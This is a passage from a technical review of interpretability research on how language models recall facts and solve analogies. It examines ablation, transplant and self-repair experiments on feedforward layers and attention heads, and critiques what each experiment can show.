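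*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) later found similar arithmetic in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal vectors for individual words and calculated, for instance, Athens − Greece + China. The nearest word was the right capital 47% of the time, or 80% when they first multiplied the vectors by matrices taken from attention heads that copy the meaning of words. On their project page, they speculate that late feedforward layers have learned to work in the space these heads write to, and that the vectors Merullo and colleagues transplanted may be the same as their own. Because they did the arithmetic outside the model, their experiment shows that the structure is available in Llama-2-7B, but not that the model uses it to name capitals.

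### Removing the layers from the top down

A layer can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, so Merullo and colleagues tested necessity by removing the last feedforward layer, then the last two, and so on, leaving the attention heads in place. They used pairs of nearly identical prompts in which the model could copy the answer from one prompt (extractive) but not the other (abstractive).

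Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 feedforward layers reduced accuracy on the coloured-objects task by 17% in the extractive version and by 73%, to 1%, in the abstractive version. The paper doesn't specify whether these drops are relative or in percentage points. The 73% must be in points, which puts the intact model at about 74%, because a relative drop of that size ending at 1% would have started below 4%, too low for a useful test. The 17% is presumably in points as well.

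The claim in Pavlick's slides that feedforward layers "play no role" in the extractive task is too strong. A loss of 17 points is not negligible, and the test removed only about a third of BLOOM's feedforward layers, leaving the other 46 in place.

The largest effect, a 73-point drop, also has little to do with factual knowledge, because the two versions of the coloured-objects task differ in whether the answer needs a capital letter. If the ablated BLOOM output "brown" instead of "Brown", the answer counted as wrong even though the colour was right. The drop is evidence about a learned transformation from one word form to another. Applying this result to recalling the capital of Poland relies on the two tasks having similar stages and transplant results.

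The capital-city pairs have a different complication, because a model that is told the capital of Poland is Warsaw and then asked for it can either copy "Warsaw" from the prompt or recall it. Success after the ablation shows that copying works without the late feedforward layers, but the intact model may still use both routes. Pavlick's talk describes separating them by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of Poland is London, so that "London" indicates copying and "Warsaw" indicates recall. Larger Pythia models gave the memorised answer more often, and models of every size did so more often when the country was common in the training data.

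Success on the extractive prompts also does not rule out general damage, which could make recall fail first because it is the harder task. Suppose the intact model has a logit margin of 6 when it can copy the answer and 3 when it has to recall it, and the ablation lowers both by 4. The model still copies correctly, with a margin of 2, but fails at recall, with a margin of −1.

### Putting one vector back

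A repair experiment in GPT-2 medium is better evidence that the removed layers did something specific. Removing the top third of the model's feedforward layers cut its accuracy on the abstractive coloured-objects task from 41% to 4.5%. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the missing outputs with a single uppercasing vector, accuracy rose to 29.5%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

The vector was the same for every prompt, so it could not have supplied the colour of the sheet of paper, such as brown or silver. Where adding the vector restored the correct answer, the ablated model must still have had the colour but lacked the step of capitalising it. A constant vector would probably not have restored so many answers if the ablation had scrambled the residual stream more generally. In a related test without a worked example in the prompt, inserting a vector raised accuracy from 5.6%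 to 33.0%.

The repair also shows how much the result depends on the type of ablation. One constant can replace part of what the removed layers contribute, so that part is common to all the prompts. Removing the layers amounts to zero ablation and deletes this common part. Mean ablation would keep it if the averages came from prompts that all require a capital letter. The same layers might then look far less important, even though the model uses them in the same way.

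### Why removing a group leaves single layers untested

The removals show that the late feedforward layers are jointly necessary for the abstractive coloured-objects task, at least under zero ablation. Showing that the individual layers were redundant would also require removing each one alone, and Merullo and colleagues report single-layer transplants but no single-layer removals.

The two cases below give the same results when an experimenter removes three late layers from the top down. They differ only in the last column.

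| How the model produces the answer | Top layer removed | Top two removed | All three removed | Only the lowest of the three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest layer matters | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Any one of the three is enough | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

On the Poland prompt, the logit lens result fits the first row at least as well as the second. Layer 19 made the switch and may have been individually necessary there, or a later layer might have supplied "Warsaw" if layer 19 had not. We cannot tell which by observing the intact model, because a backup would be inactive as long as layer 19 works.

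Removing feedforward layers from the top down tests each layer in a model that has already lost every feedforward layer above it. The last layer is tested with all the others in place, but layer 19 is tested only after four others have been removed. If accuracy collapses when layer 19 is removed, that layer may be essential in the intact model, or it may have become essential because its backups are gone.

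Averaging over prompts can make layers look redundant even when no prompt has a backup layer. Suppose the intact model is always right, each prompt depends on exactly one of eight late layers, and an equal share of prompts depends on each layer. Removing any one layer then lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and removing all eight lowers it by 100. Each layer looks fairly unimportant and the group looks essential, but the single effects add up to exactly the joint effect, so the interaction is zero. Merullo and colleagues' results are also compatible with this case, since the layer at which the answer takes over could differ between prompts.

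In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) removed one feedforward layer at a time from a conventional transformer and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Removing layers near the beginning or end raised perplexity more than removing those in the middle, so late feedforward layers may not be dispensable even one at a time. But perplexity is averaged over all kinds of text, and a layer could matter for predicting ordinary words without mattering for recalling capitals.

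The researchers also trained MemoryLLM, a modified model whose feedforward layers receive only the embedding of the current token instead of the residual stream. In this model, the importance of single layers dropped sharply after the first few. The researchers infer that the outputs of later layers could stay out of the graphics processor's memory permanently with little disruption. However, removing layers one at a time cannot show that leaving out all the later ones together would cause little disruption.

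### Which relations and models show the pattern

Merullo and colleagues chose by hand both the layer that supplied the vector and the layers that received it. Their choices suited GPT-2 medium, and the transplants worked less well in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Other layers might work better in GPT-J, or the model might spread the function over several components so that no single output captures it.

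The stages also appeared mainly for one-to-one relations, in which each argument has one answer and each answer belongs to one argument. Countries and their capitals mostly fit this pattern, but people and their nationalities do not, because many people share a nationality. In GPT-2 medium, the argument barely rose in the middle layers for prompts about nationality, official languages and animal categories. The model was often right without these visible stages, with 73.2% accuracy on nationality and 71.2% on languages. The stages were not a reliable sign of success either, since they appeared in the task of adding "un-" to adjectives, where accuracy was only 12.0%.

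Research on a newer model suggests the same. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to two-step tasks in Llama 3 (3B), such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. On that task, the English opposite clearly appeared before the Spanish answer. When the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director did not appear at all, even on prompts the model answered correctly. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate signal was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

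Whether the intermediate step appeared was much more strongly related to geometry (r² = 0.65). The step tended to be missing when adding one fixed vector to the question's embedding gave a good approximation of the answer's unembedding vector. In those cases, the model may go straight from the film to the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick also used interventions to check the causal role of the intermediate step.

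### Later tests of the split between recall and copying

The closest later test is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), which shares a first author with the 2023 study. The researchers edited feedforward layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B instead of removing them. They split the weight matrices into many simple components and ranked these by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's average prediction error rises when a component changes. Components used for many different inputs rank higher than those used for only a few. The researchers deleted the low-ranking components from two of the three matrices in each layer, keeping 60% of the total curvature.

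| Task | Share of the intact model's accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recall | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The second and third rows resemble the extractive and abstractive prompts of 2023. For one set of trivia questions, the prompts differed only in whether they included the relevant Wikipedia article. The edit again hurt recall more than it hurt finding an answer in the text, this time in a newer model and on standard benchmarks. The loss was much smaller than in BLOOM, as expected from an edit that leaves much of each layer working.

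The losses also varied by relation. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the intact model. Capitals of well-known countries may therefore be among the facts least affected by this kind of edit, and an experiment on them could understate the damage to rarer facts.

Arithmetic suffered even more than recall, so these parts of the layers are not used only for recall. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the intact one but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Because the researchers edited the three layers together, their main result, like the one from 2023, does not show whether any one layer would have been enough.

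In other cases, weakening feedforward layers makes a model more likely to state a fact. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, replaced feedforward weights in Pythia-1B with a simplified approximation. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. Some of this rise occurs because probabilities must sum to one. But if the simplification had only suppressed "the" and "a", and the probabilities of all other words had risen in proportion, "Spain" would have reached about 0.18, so it also gained relative to other words.

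The intact Pythia-1B could recall that Madrid is in Spain. It continued with "the north of Spain", and it gave "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of". In the first case, a generic continuation ranked above the country's name. A test that checks only the next token would count this as failed recall, and would mistake the simplified model's correct answer for knowledge that the intact model lacked.

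The same researchers trained a two-layer transformer, in which the separate roles of attention and feedforward layers are easier to see. In its training sequences, a trigger token was followed half the time by a token to copy from earlier in the sequence and half the time by a fixed noise token. The full model learned to predict both. When they removed the second feedforward layer, the model copied the right token with probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the fixed association, while attention did the copying. This supports the 2023 contrast in a case where the experimenters knew exactly what the model had to learn, though a two-layer model has little room for redundancy.

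Jaiswal and colleagues tried a milder intervention in MemoryLLM, scaling down the outputs of all its feedforward layers. Halving the outputs reduced accuracy by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On four tasks they class as reasoning, accuracy fell by 1% to 11%. They conclude that feedforward layers matter more for recall than for reasoning.

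The comparison is weaker than it looks. Winogrande, one of the reasoning tasks, offers two choices, and the intact model scored only 52%, so removing layers could hardly bring it closer to chance. LAMBADA is a doubtful test of recall because the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. The science questions are a fairer test of recall, but this architecture makes feedforward layers process single tokens without context, which may push them towards storing facts.

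Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered models between copying and recall by adding vectors at chosen layers and positions. They could induce copying from several places in the prompt. Restoring recall was more fragile and depended on intervening at the tokens of the answer given in the prompt. This difference is consistent with copying and recall relying on partly different components, but it does not show that recall depends on the late feedforward layers. Attention can also contribute to recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than feedforward layers do at the last token of the subject.

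## Where do newer models recall facts and solve analogies?

The standard account of factual recall comes from experiments on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and Geva and colleagues concluded that early and middle feedforward layers first add facts about the subject to the residual stream. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", these layers add facts about the company at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, where attention heads in later layers use it to extract "Apple" from the subject's position. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early feedforward layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the top 50 decoded tokens fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention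 outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30%. Attention was more important for extraction. On 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's answer as its top token.

### Several layers for one fact

Both teams worked mostly with windows of several layers, so it is unclear how much any single layer contributes. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original run. Restoring one layer's feedforward output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. The best-placed window at the subject's last token raised the probability to 15.0%. Split evenly, that gain of 6.5 percentage points is about 0.65 points per layer, which would look negligible in a single-layer test. The layers' effects may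 therefore just add up, with no layer backing up or depending on another.

Geva and colleagues repeated their attention knockouts while varying how many layers they blocked at once. In GPT-2, stopping the last position from attending to the relation's tokens made no significant difference when they blocked only one layer, but it did when they blocked more. Geva and colleagues suggest that several layers process this information. A single-layer knockout can't show that a layer is irrelevant, because the last position can still attend to the same tokens in the next layer.

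Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the individual layers that a fact requires in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors at Merkel's name and still get "German". They then tried to skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. They inserted vectors from a run about Bill Gates in the skipped layers, so a skip that was too long produced "English". In their illustration, Merkel's embedding can skip to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and layer 4's output can skip to layer 8.

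For most facts, the model needed more than one layer, the layers were often not adjacent, and the last of them was in the early or middle part of the model. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. These alternative sets contained more layers and extended deeper into the model.

Each layer in such a set is necessary only while the experimenter bypasses the layers outside the set. In the intact model, a layer that belongs to one sufficient set but not to another is not individually necessary, assuming that adding layers does no harm. Hochman and colleagues' results are direct evidence of redundancy in recall, although skipping layers gives the remaining ones inputs they would not normally receive. The results are consistent with the finding that late feedforward layers can be jointly necessary, because Hochman and colleagues froze only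 the subject's position, and the last position still went through every layer.

Parallel routes can also combine instead of replacing each other. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how four open models recall facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. On one route, the year changes the representation at the subject's last token, and attention heads read the answer from there. On the other, information about the year reaches the last position directly, and feedforward layers there use it to favor the right answer. On most prompts, the models used both routes, and their contributions added up.

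### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could recall. One of its tests, severing, starts like Meng and colleagues' experiment. The researchers add noise to the subject, restore the residual stream at the subject's last token and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. They then repeat the restoration while holding selected attention or feedforward outputs at their noisy values. If less of the probability returns, the restored information had been passing through those outputs.

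The researchers severed the layers where each kind of component had its most concentrated effect. For attention in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this was the fourth layer.

| Model | Loss of recovery, feedforward severed | Loss of recovery, attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

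The 8.25% is a reduction in the recovered probability, not in accuracy. By this test, attention barely matters in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. However, zeroing the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers at the subject's last token substantially lowered the model's "objects rate", the share of its top 50 tokens that resemble words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the large drop came from zeroing early feedforward layers instead.

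According to the paper, the disagreement arises because information can take another path through attention when one route is blocked, whereas a feedforward layer processes each token separately, so severing it directly interrupts the flow. If neighbouring attention layers carry the same information, severing the most important one changes little, but zeroing five in a row removes the alternatives too. The early attention layers would then be jointly necessary, even though no single one is.

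The two tests also differ in other ways that could contribute to the difference in results. Severing begins by restoring the residual stream, which already contains what earlier attention layers added. It then replaces an output with its noisy version, while the knockout replaces it with zero, which also removes any constant that later layers rely on. Severing tracks the probability of one answer, while the objects rate covers many words related to the subject, and a model could lose many of those words and still predict the answer. Zeroing one attention layer and then five, using the same measure, would show how much of the difference comes from the number of layers.

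The division between families has exceptions. Zeroing early attention also caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were inconsistent. Qwen models relied on early attention even when the subject was a single token, so they do not seem to need it just to combine the several tokens of a long name. Feedforward layer size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern either. The severing results also show that feedforward layers remain important in Qwen models, so early attention probably contributes to recall alongside them.

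### Can an ablation separate recall from reasoning?

If an ablation hurts recall more than another task, recall may simply be harder. The evidence is stronger if a second ablation hurts the other task more, because difficulty alone cannot explain both results. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning prompts. Some reasoning prompts were puzzles that require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

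The researchers labelled layers, heads and neurons as specialised for one task if their activity differed reliably between the two tasks. They then zeroed or replaced the specialised parts.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-specialised | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning-specialised | −3% | −14% |
| Random control of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Each ablation mainly hurt the task it targeted, and the control ablation had little effect on either task. This suggests that the two tasks depend on partly different components. But most recall survived the recall ablation, even though the researchers had labelled 15 of the 28 layers as recall-specialised. Zeroing 15 whole layers would almost certainly have ruined both tasks, so the ablation must have been much narrower, but the paper doesn't specify how much of each layer was disabled. Recall could have survived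 because of backups, untouched parts of the same layers, or components that the labels missed. The labels are based on activity, so they show that a layer behaves differently during recall but not that recall depends on it.

The experiment is also small, with 30 prompts per task. Each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a loss of 15 points is four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts are easy to solve by copying. One asks which continent Paris is in after stating that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. For these prompts, the split between recall and reasoning may be closer to the earlier split between recall and copying. The labels don't support the paper's summary that early layers handle recall and deeper ones handle reasoning, since the three reasoning-specialised layers were 1, 2 and 18.

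### Where analogies succeed and fail

A model can recall every fact in an analogy and still get the analogy wrong. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" (answer: "George Orwell"). They kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They also discarded analogies that the model could solve without the first pair or without "Jane Austen", since simple association might be enough to solve them. The models failed 43–57% of the remaining analogies. Discarding the easy ones probably raised this share, but the failures were not due to missing knowledge.

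For each model, the researchers sampled 500 analogies that it solved and 500 that it failed. They then blocked the final "to" from attending to one earlier part of the prompt at a time, in windows of one-fifth of the layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers clearly reduced accuracy. The effect of blocking "Jane Austen" appeared in slightly earlier layers. Information about the first pair had presumably gathered at "Jane Austen" by then, so the final "to" could get it without attending to "Persuasion". On failed analogies, blocking "as" in the early and middle layers often changed the answer, which suggested that something was going wrong there.

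Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out what these positions contained. This method inserts a vector from one prompt into another and lets the model describe it. To check for facts about an entity, they placed its vector at the end of a list of short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East". To check for the relation, they used a list of pairs with named relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", followed by "Persuasion is to" and the vector from "Jane Austen". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present.

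Facts about "Jane Austen" and "1984" were decodable up to the middle and upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy. The relation was decodable much less often when the model failed. The decoding prompt weakens this evidence because it names the other member of the pair. A model can infer "author of" from "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" even if the vector contains only her identity. The gap between solved and failed analogies still needs explaining, but it does not prove that the relation was missing from the vector when the model failed.

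In the repair experiments, Lee and colleagues first replaced the opening pair of a failed analogy with one from a solved analogy that used the same relation (official language, author or composer). If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector from the second entity ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as". They tried each combination of source and destination layers and reported the best one.

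| Model | Fixed overall | Fixed by a new first pair | Remaining failures fixed by copying the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |

About two-thirds of the failed analogies still failed when given a first pair that had worked in another analogy. The models therefore had difficulty beyond extracting the relation, and often seemed unable to apply it to the new entity. Copying worked best when vectors were taken from early to middle layers at the second entity and inserted into early layers at "as". The inserted information probably needs several more layers of processing before the final position can use it.

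The researchers chose the best of many layer combinations, which will have inflated the gains unless they tested that choice on separate analogies. Copying in the vector of an unrelated entity would be a useful control, because any disturbance might turn some wrong answers into right ones. The repair can show that the copied vector is enough to rescue an answer, but not that the model needs the same layers when it succeeds unaided.

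In Lee and colleagues' other task, the model had to choose which of two short stories was analogous to a source story. The wrong option shared more nouns with the source story than the right one did. Each question appeared twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted as correct only if the model was right both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. The researchers used the chat versions of Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, along with Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from a newer generation than Gemma-7B. Llama answered 42% of the 360 questions correctly, Qwen 55% and Gemma 61%.

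A simple classifier used the outputs of Qwen's attention heads to distinguish analogous pairs of stories from pairs that only sounded similar, with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. The researchers also counted how often a word in one story and a word in the other were each other's closest match inside the model, as "house" and "lungs" were in one example. The source story had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the distractor when the model chose correctly, especially in the middle layers, but fewer in most layers when it chose wrongly. These measurements indicate where the model holds information about the analogy, but showing that it needs those layers would require an ablation.

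### Attention heads for abstract patterns

Some analogies require no factual knowledge. Given "lamp river lamp" and "stone glass stone", a model should continue "paper cloud" with "paper", following the pattern ABA. Under the alternative pattern, ABB, the answer would be "cloud". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama3-70B solved 95% of such sequences of random words.

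Some attention heads track a word's role separately from the word itself. They were found by copying the outputs of individual heads between prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words in each example and mark their roles. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word in the unfinished example that has the predicted role.

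Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads of each type cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest effect when copied. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. As a control, they ablated the same number of heads from the same layers, choosing those with the smallest effects. This did comparable damage only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model. Each type therefore contains a group of heads that is jointly necessary, and the damage does not come simply from losing that many heads in those layers. Random heads would have been a stricter control than the least relevant ones. The cumulative test also does not show whether any head after the first is necessary by itself.

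The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82). A function vector is a sum of head outputs that carries the task shown in a prompt's examples, much like the capital-city vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted. These vectors may not be purely abstract, since Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that they change when the same task appears as a multiple-choice question. A different small set of heads represented concepts such as "antonym" consistently across formats, and could do so even when the model answered incorrectly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) likewise reports that the heads that drive performance are not those that represent the concept most consistently. An ablation that destroys performance may therefore leave the representation of the relation intact.

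Later research suggests that the three types of head are one solution among several. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two types. Instead, successive layers rotated the vector at the last position so that the output layer could decode the right word from it.

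The variety of the training data strongly affected what the models learned. Li and Webb replaced the internal marker of one role with that of the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it switched 5% of the time in models that had learned two rules and 95% of the time in models that had learned ten. Networks without attention also passed this test when their training data was varied enough. The heads in Llama3-70B may therefore be necessary for that model but not for the task itself.

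### What recall and analogy share

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) divides analogy into aligning the relations in two domains and applying the resulting mapping. When the answer is a fact, applying the mapping includes recalling that fact. The prompts in the table differ in how the model identifies the relation and in whether the answer is already in the prompt.

| Step | "The author of 1984 is" | "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" | "lamp river lamp, stone glass stone, paper cloud" |
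|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the relation | Read it from "author of" | Infer it from the first pair | Infer it from the repeated words |
| Gather facts about the subject | Needed for "1984" | Needed for "1984" | Not needed |
| Produce the answer | Extract "George Orwell" | Extract "George Orwell" | Copy "paper" from the prompt |

Removing the early layers that enrich "1984" should therefore hurt performance on the first two prompts, and hurt it less on the third if those layers are specific to facts. Disrupting the transfer of the relation from "Jane Austen" should hurt the analogy but not direct recall. Lee and colleagues saw this second pattern without ablation, in analogies that models failed even though they could state both facts when the prompt named the relation.

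The evidence from ablations is less complete. Geva and colleagues zeroed feedforward layers during recall but not during analogies. Yang and colleagues tested abstract patterns, but not facts, when they ablated the attention heads they studied. Fartale and colleagues tested both recall and reasoning. Like analogies, their grammar puzzles require the model to infer a rule from examples, but they combined those puzzles with other reasoning prompts. A direct comparison would apply the same ablation to all three prompts in the table and include only facts that the intact model can recall.

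## Why does removing one attention layer often change the output so little?

When an experimenter removes an attention layer, later layers often make up for much of what it would have added to the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

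A small drop after an ablation does not prove that later layers responded to it, since a second route or a large margin can also preserve the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs cases in which no single ablation changes the decision, even though the model has no repair mechanism. To show that later layers responded, an experimenter has to compare their contributions before and after the ablation.

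### Measuring the compensation

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (answer: "baseball"). For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every attention and feedforward layer on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They then replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from another prompt, let the rest of the model run, and measured all the direct effects again. They averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts.

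For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, as it would be if later layers compensated. The compensatory effect measures how much the later layers changed:

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect in the intact model)

In this invented example, the ablated layer had been adding 2 to the answer's logit.

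| Component | Intact | After the ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Later feedforward layer | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| **Sum** | **1.5** | **0.9** | **−0.6** |

The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the later layers restore 70% of the loss. The feedforward layer never supports the answer, but it contributes to this recovery by opposing the answer less after the removal.

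When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 of Chinchilla on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feedforward layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations at middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

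The effect of ablating a layer depended strongly on its depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect even though the layer had almost no direct effect, because later layers build on its output. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate for their removal.

Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight line relating each prompt's direct effect to its compensatory effect explained 92% of the variance. The slope of that line, not the 92%, indicates how much of the loss the model recovered. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so the ablations still did some harm. Attention layers contributed more to the compensation after early ablations, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from feedforward layers, so the idea of a new head replacing a lost one fits that layer worst.

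### Replacement and erasure

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two kinds of change. Let u be the input and let x be a component's output, which equals u in the intact model. A later component adds f, so the final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

In erasure, f = −x, so the later component cancels whatever the first one wrote. In self-repair, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. With u = 3, the results are as follows.

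| Later component | Output in the intact model | Output after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both rows, the first component has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero. Its contribution never reaches the output under erasure, but it does under self-repair, where the later component can supply the same amount if the first is removed. An experimenter who measures only the total effect cannot distinguish these cases.

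In the toy model, "self-repair" refers only to replacement, but most papers also count reduced erasure. In practice, erasure is usually partial. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and an entire attention layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They define the repair of a head as

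self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In all three model families, many heads in later layers showed partial repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In Pythia-1B, many did so even on average over all tokens. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing a head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to what happened when Rushing and Nanda removed the head.

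Partial repair hinders the search for circuits less than complete repair would. A head that matters far more than the others will still stand out when repair hides half of its effect. Heads of moderate importance are harder to judge, especially if the model compensates for some more than for others.

### Normalisation

Some repair occurred even when heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were removed. In this model, each layer's attention heads and feedforward layer run in parallel, so no head or feedforward layer comes after the last heads. Only the final rescaling step, called normalisation, could have made up for their loss.

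Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Suppose the vector has two entries, 4 for "Warsaw" and 3 for "Kraków". Its length is 5, so the score for "Warsaw" is 4/5 = 0.80. If an ablation lowers the first entry to 3, the length falls to 4.24 and the score becomes 3/4.24 = 0.71. With the divisor still at 5, the score would have fallen to 0.60. Normalisation therefore offsets about half of the loss without any other component changing its output.

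Normalisation cannot recover a lost answer. The two cities' scores are now tied, and dividing both by the same number leaves them tied. Setting aside constant terms that some models add, normalisation can enlarge or shrink the margin between two answers but cannot reverse it.

For a head in the last layer of such a model, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

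where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. The same formula holds for a margin between two tokens. Suppose the margin is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the margin falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. A 2% change in the divisor has made up for more than a third of the head's contribution, because it applies to the entire margin.

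The divisor tends to shrink because a head that supports the right token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing the head shortens the vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A model's apparent robustness can therefore depend partly on what replaces the removed output.

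Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for up to about 30% of self-repair, but the figure is rough. They calculated it as a share of each head's direct effect, not of the total repair, and used only the tokens on which that head mattered most. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw values were too extreme to average. They recommend treating the result as evidence that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

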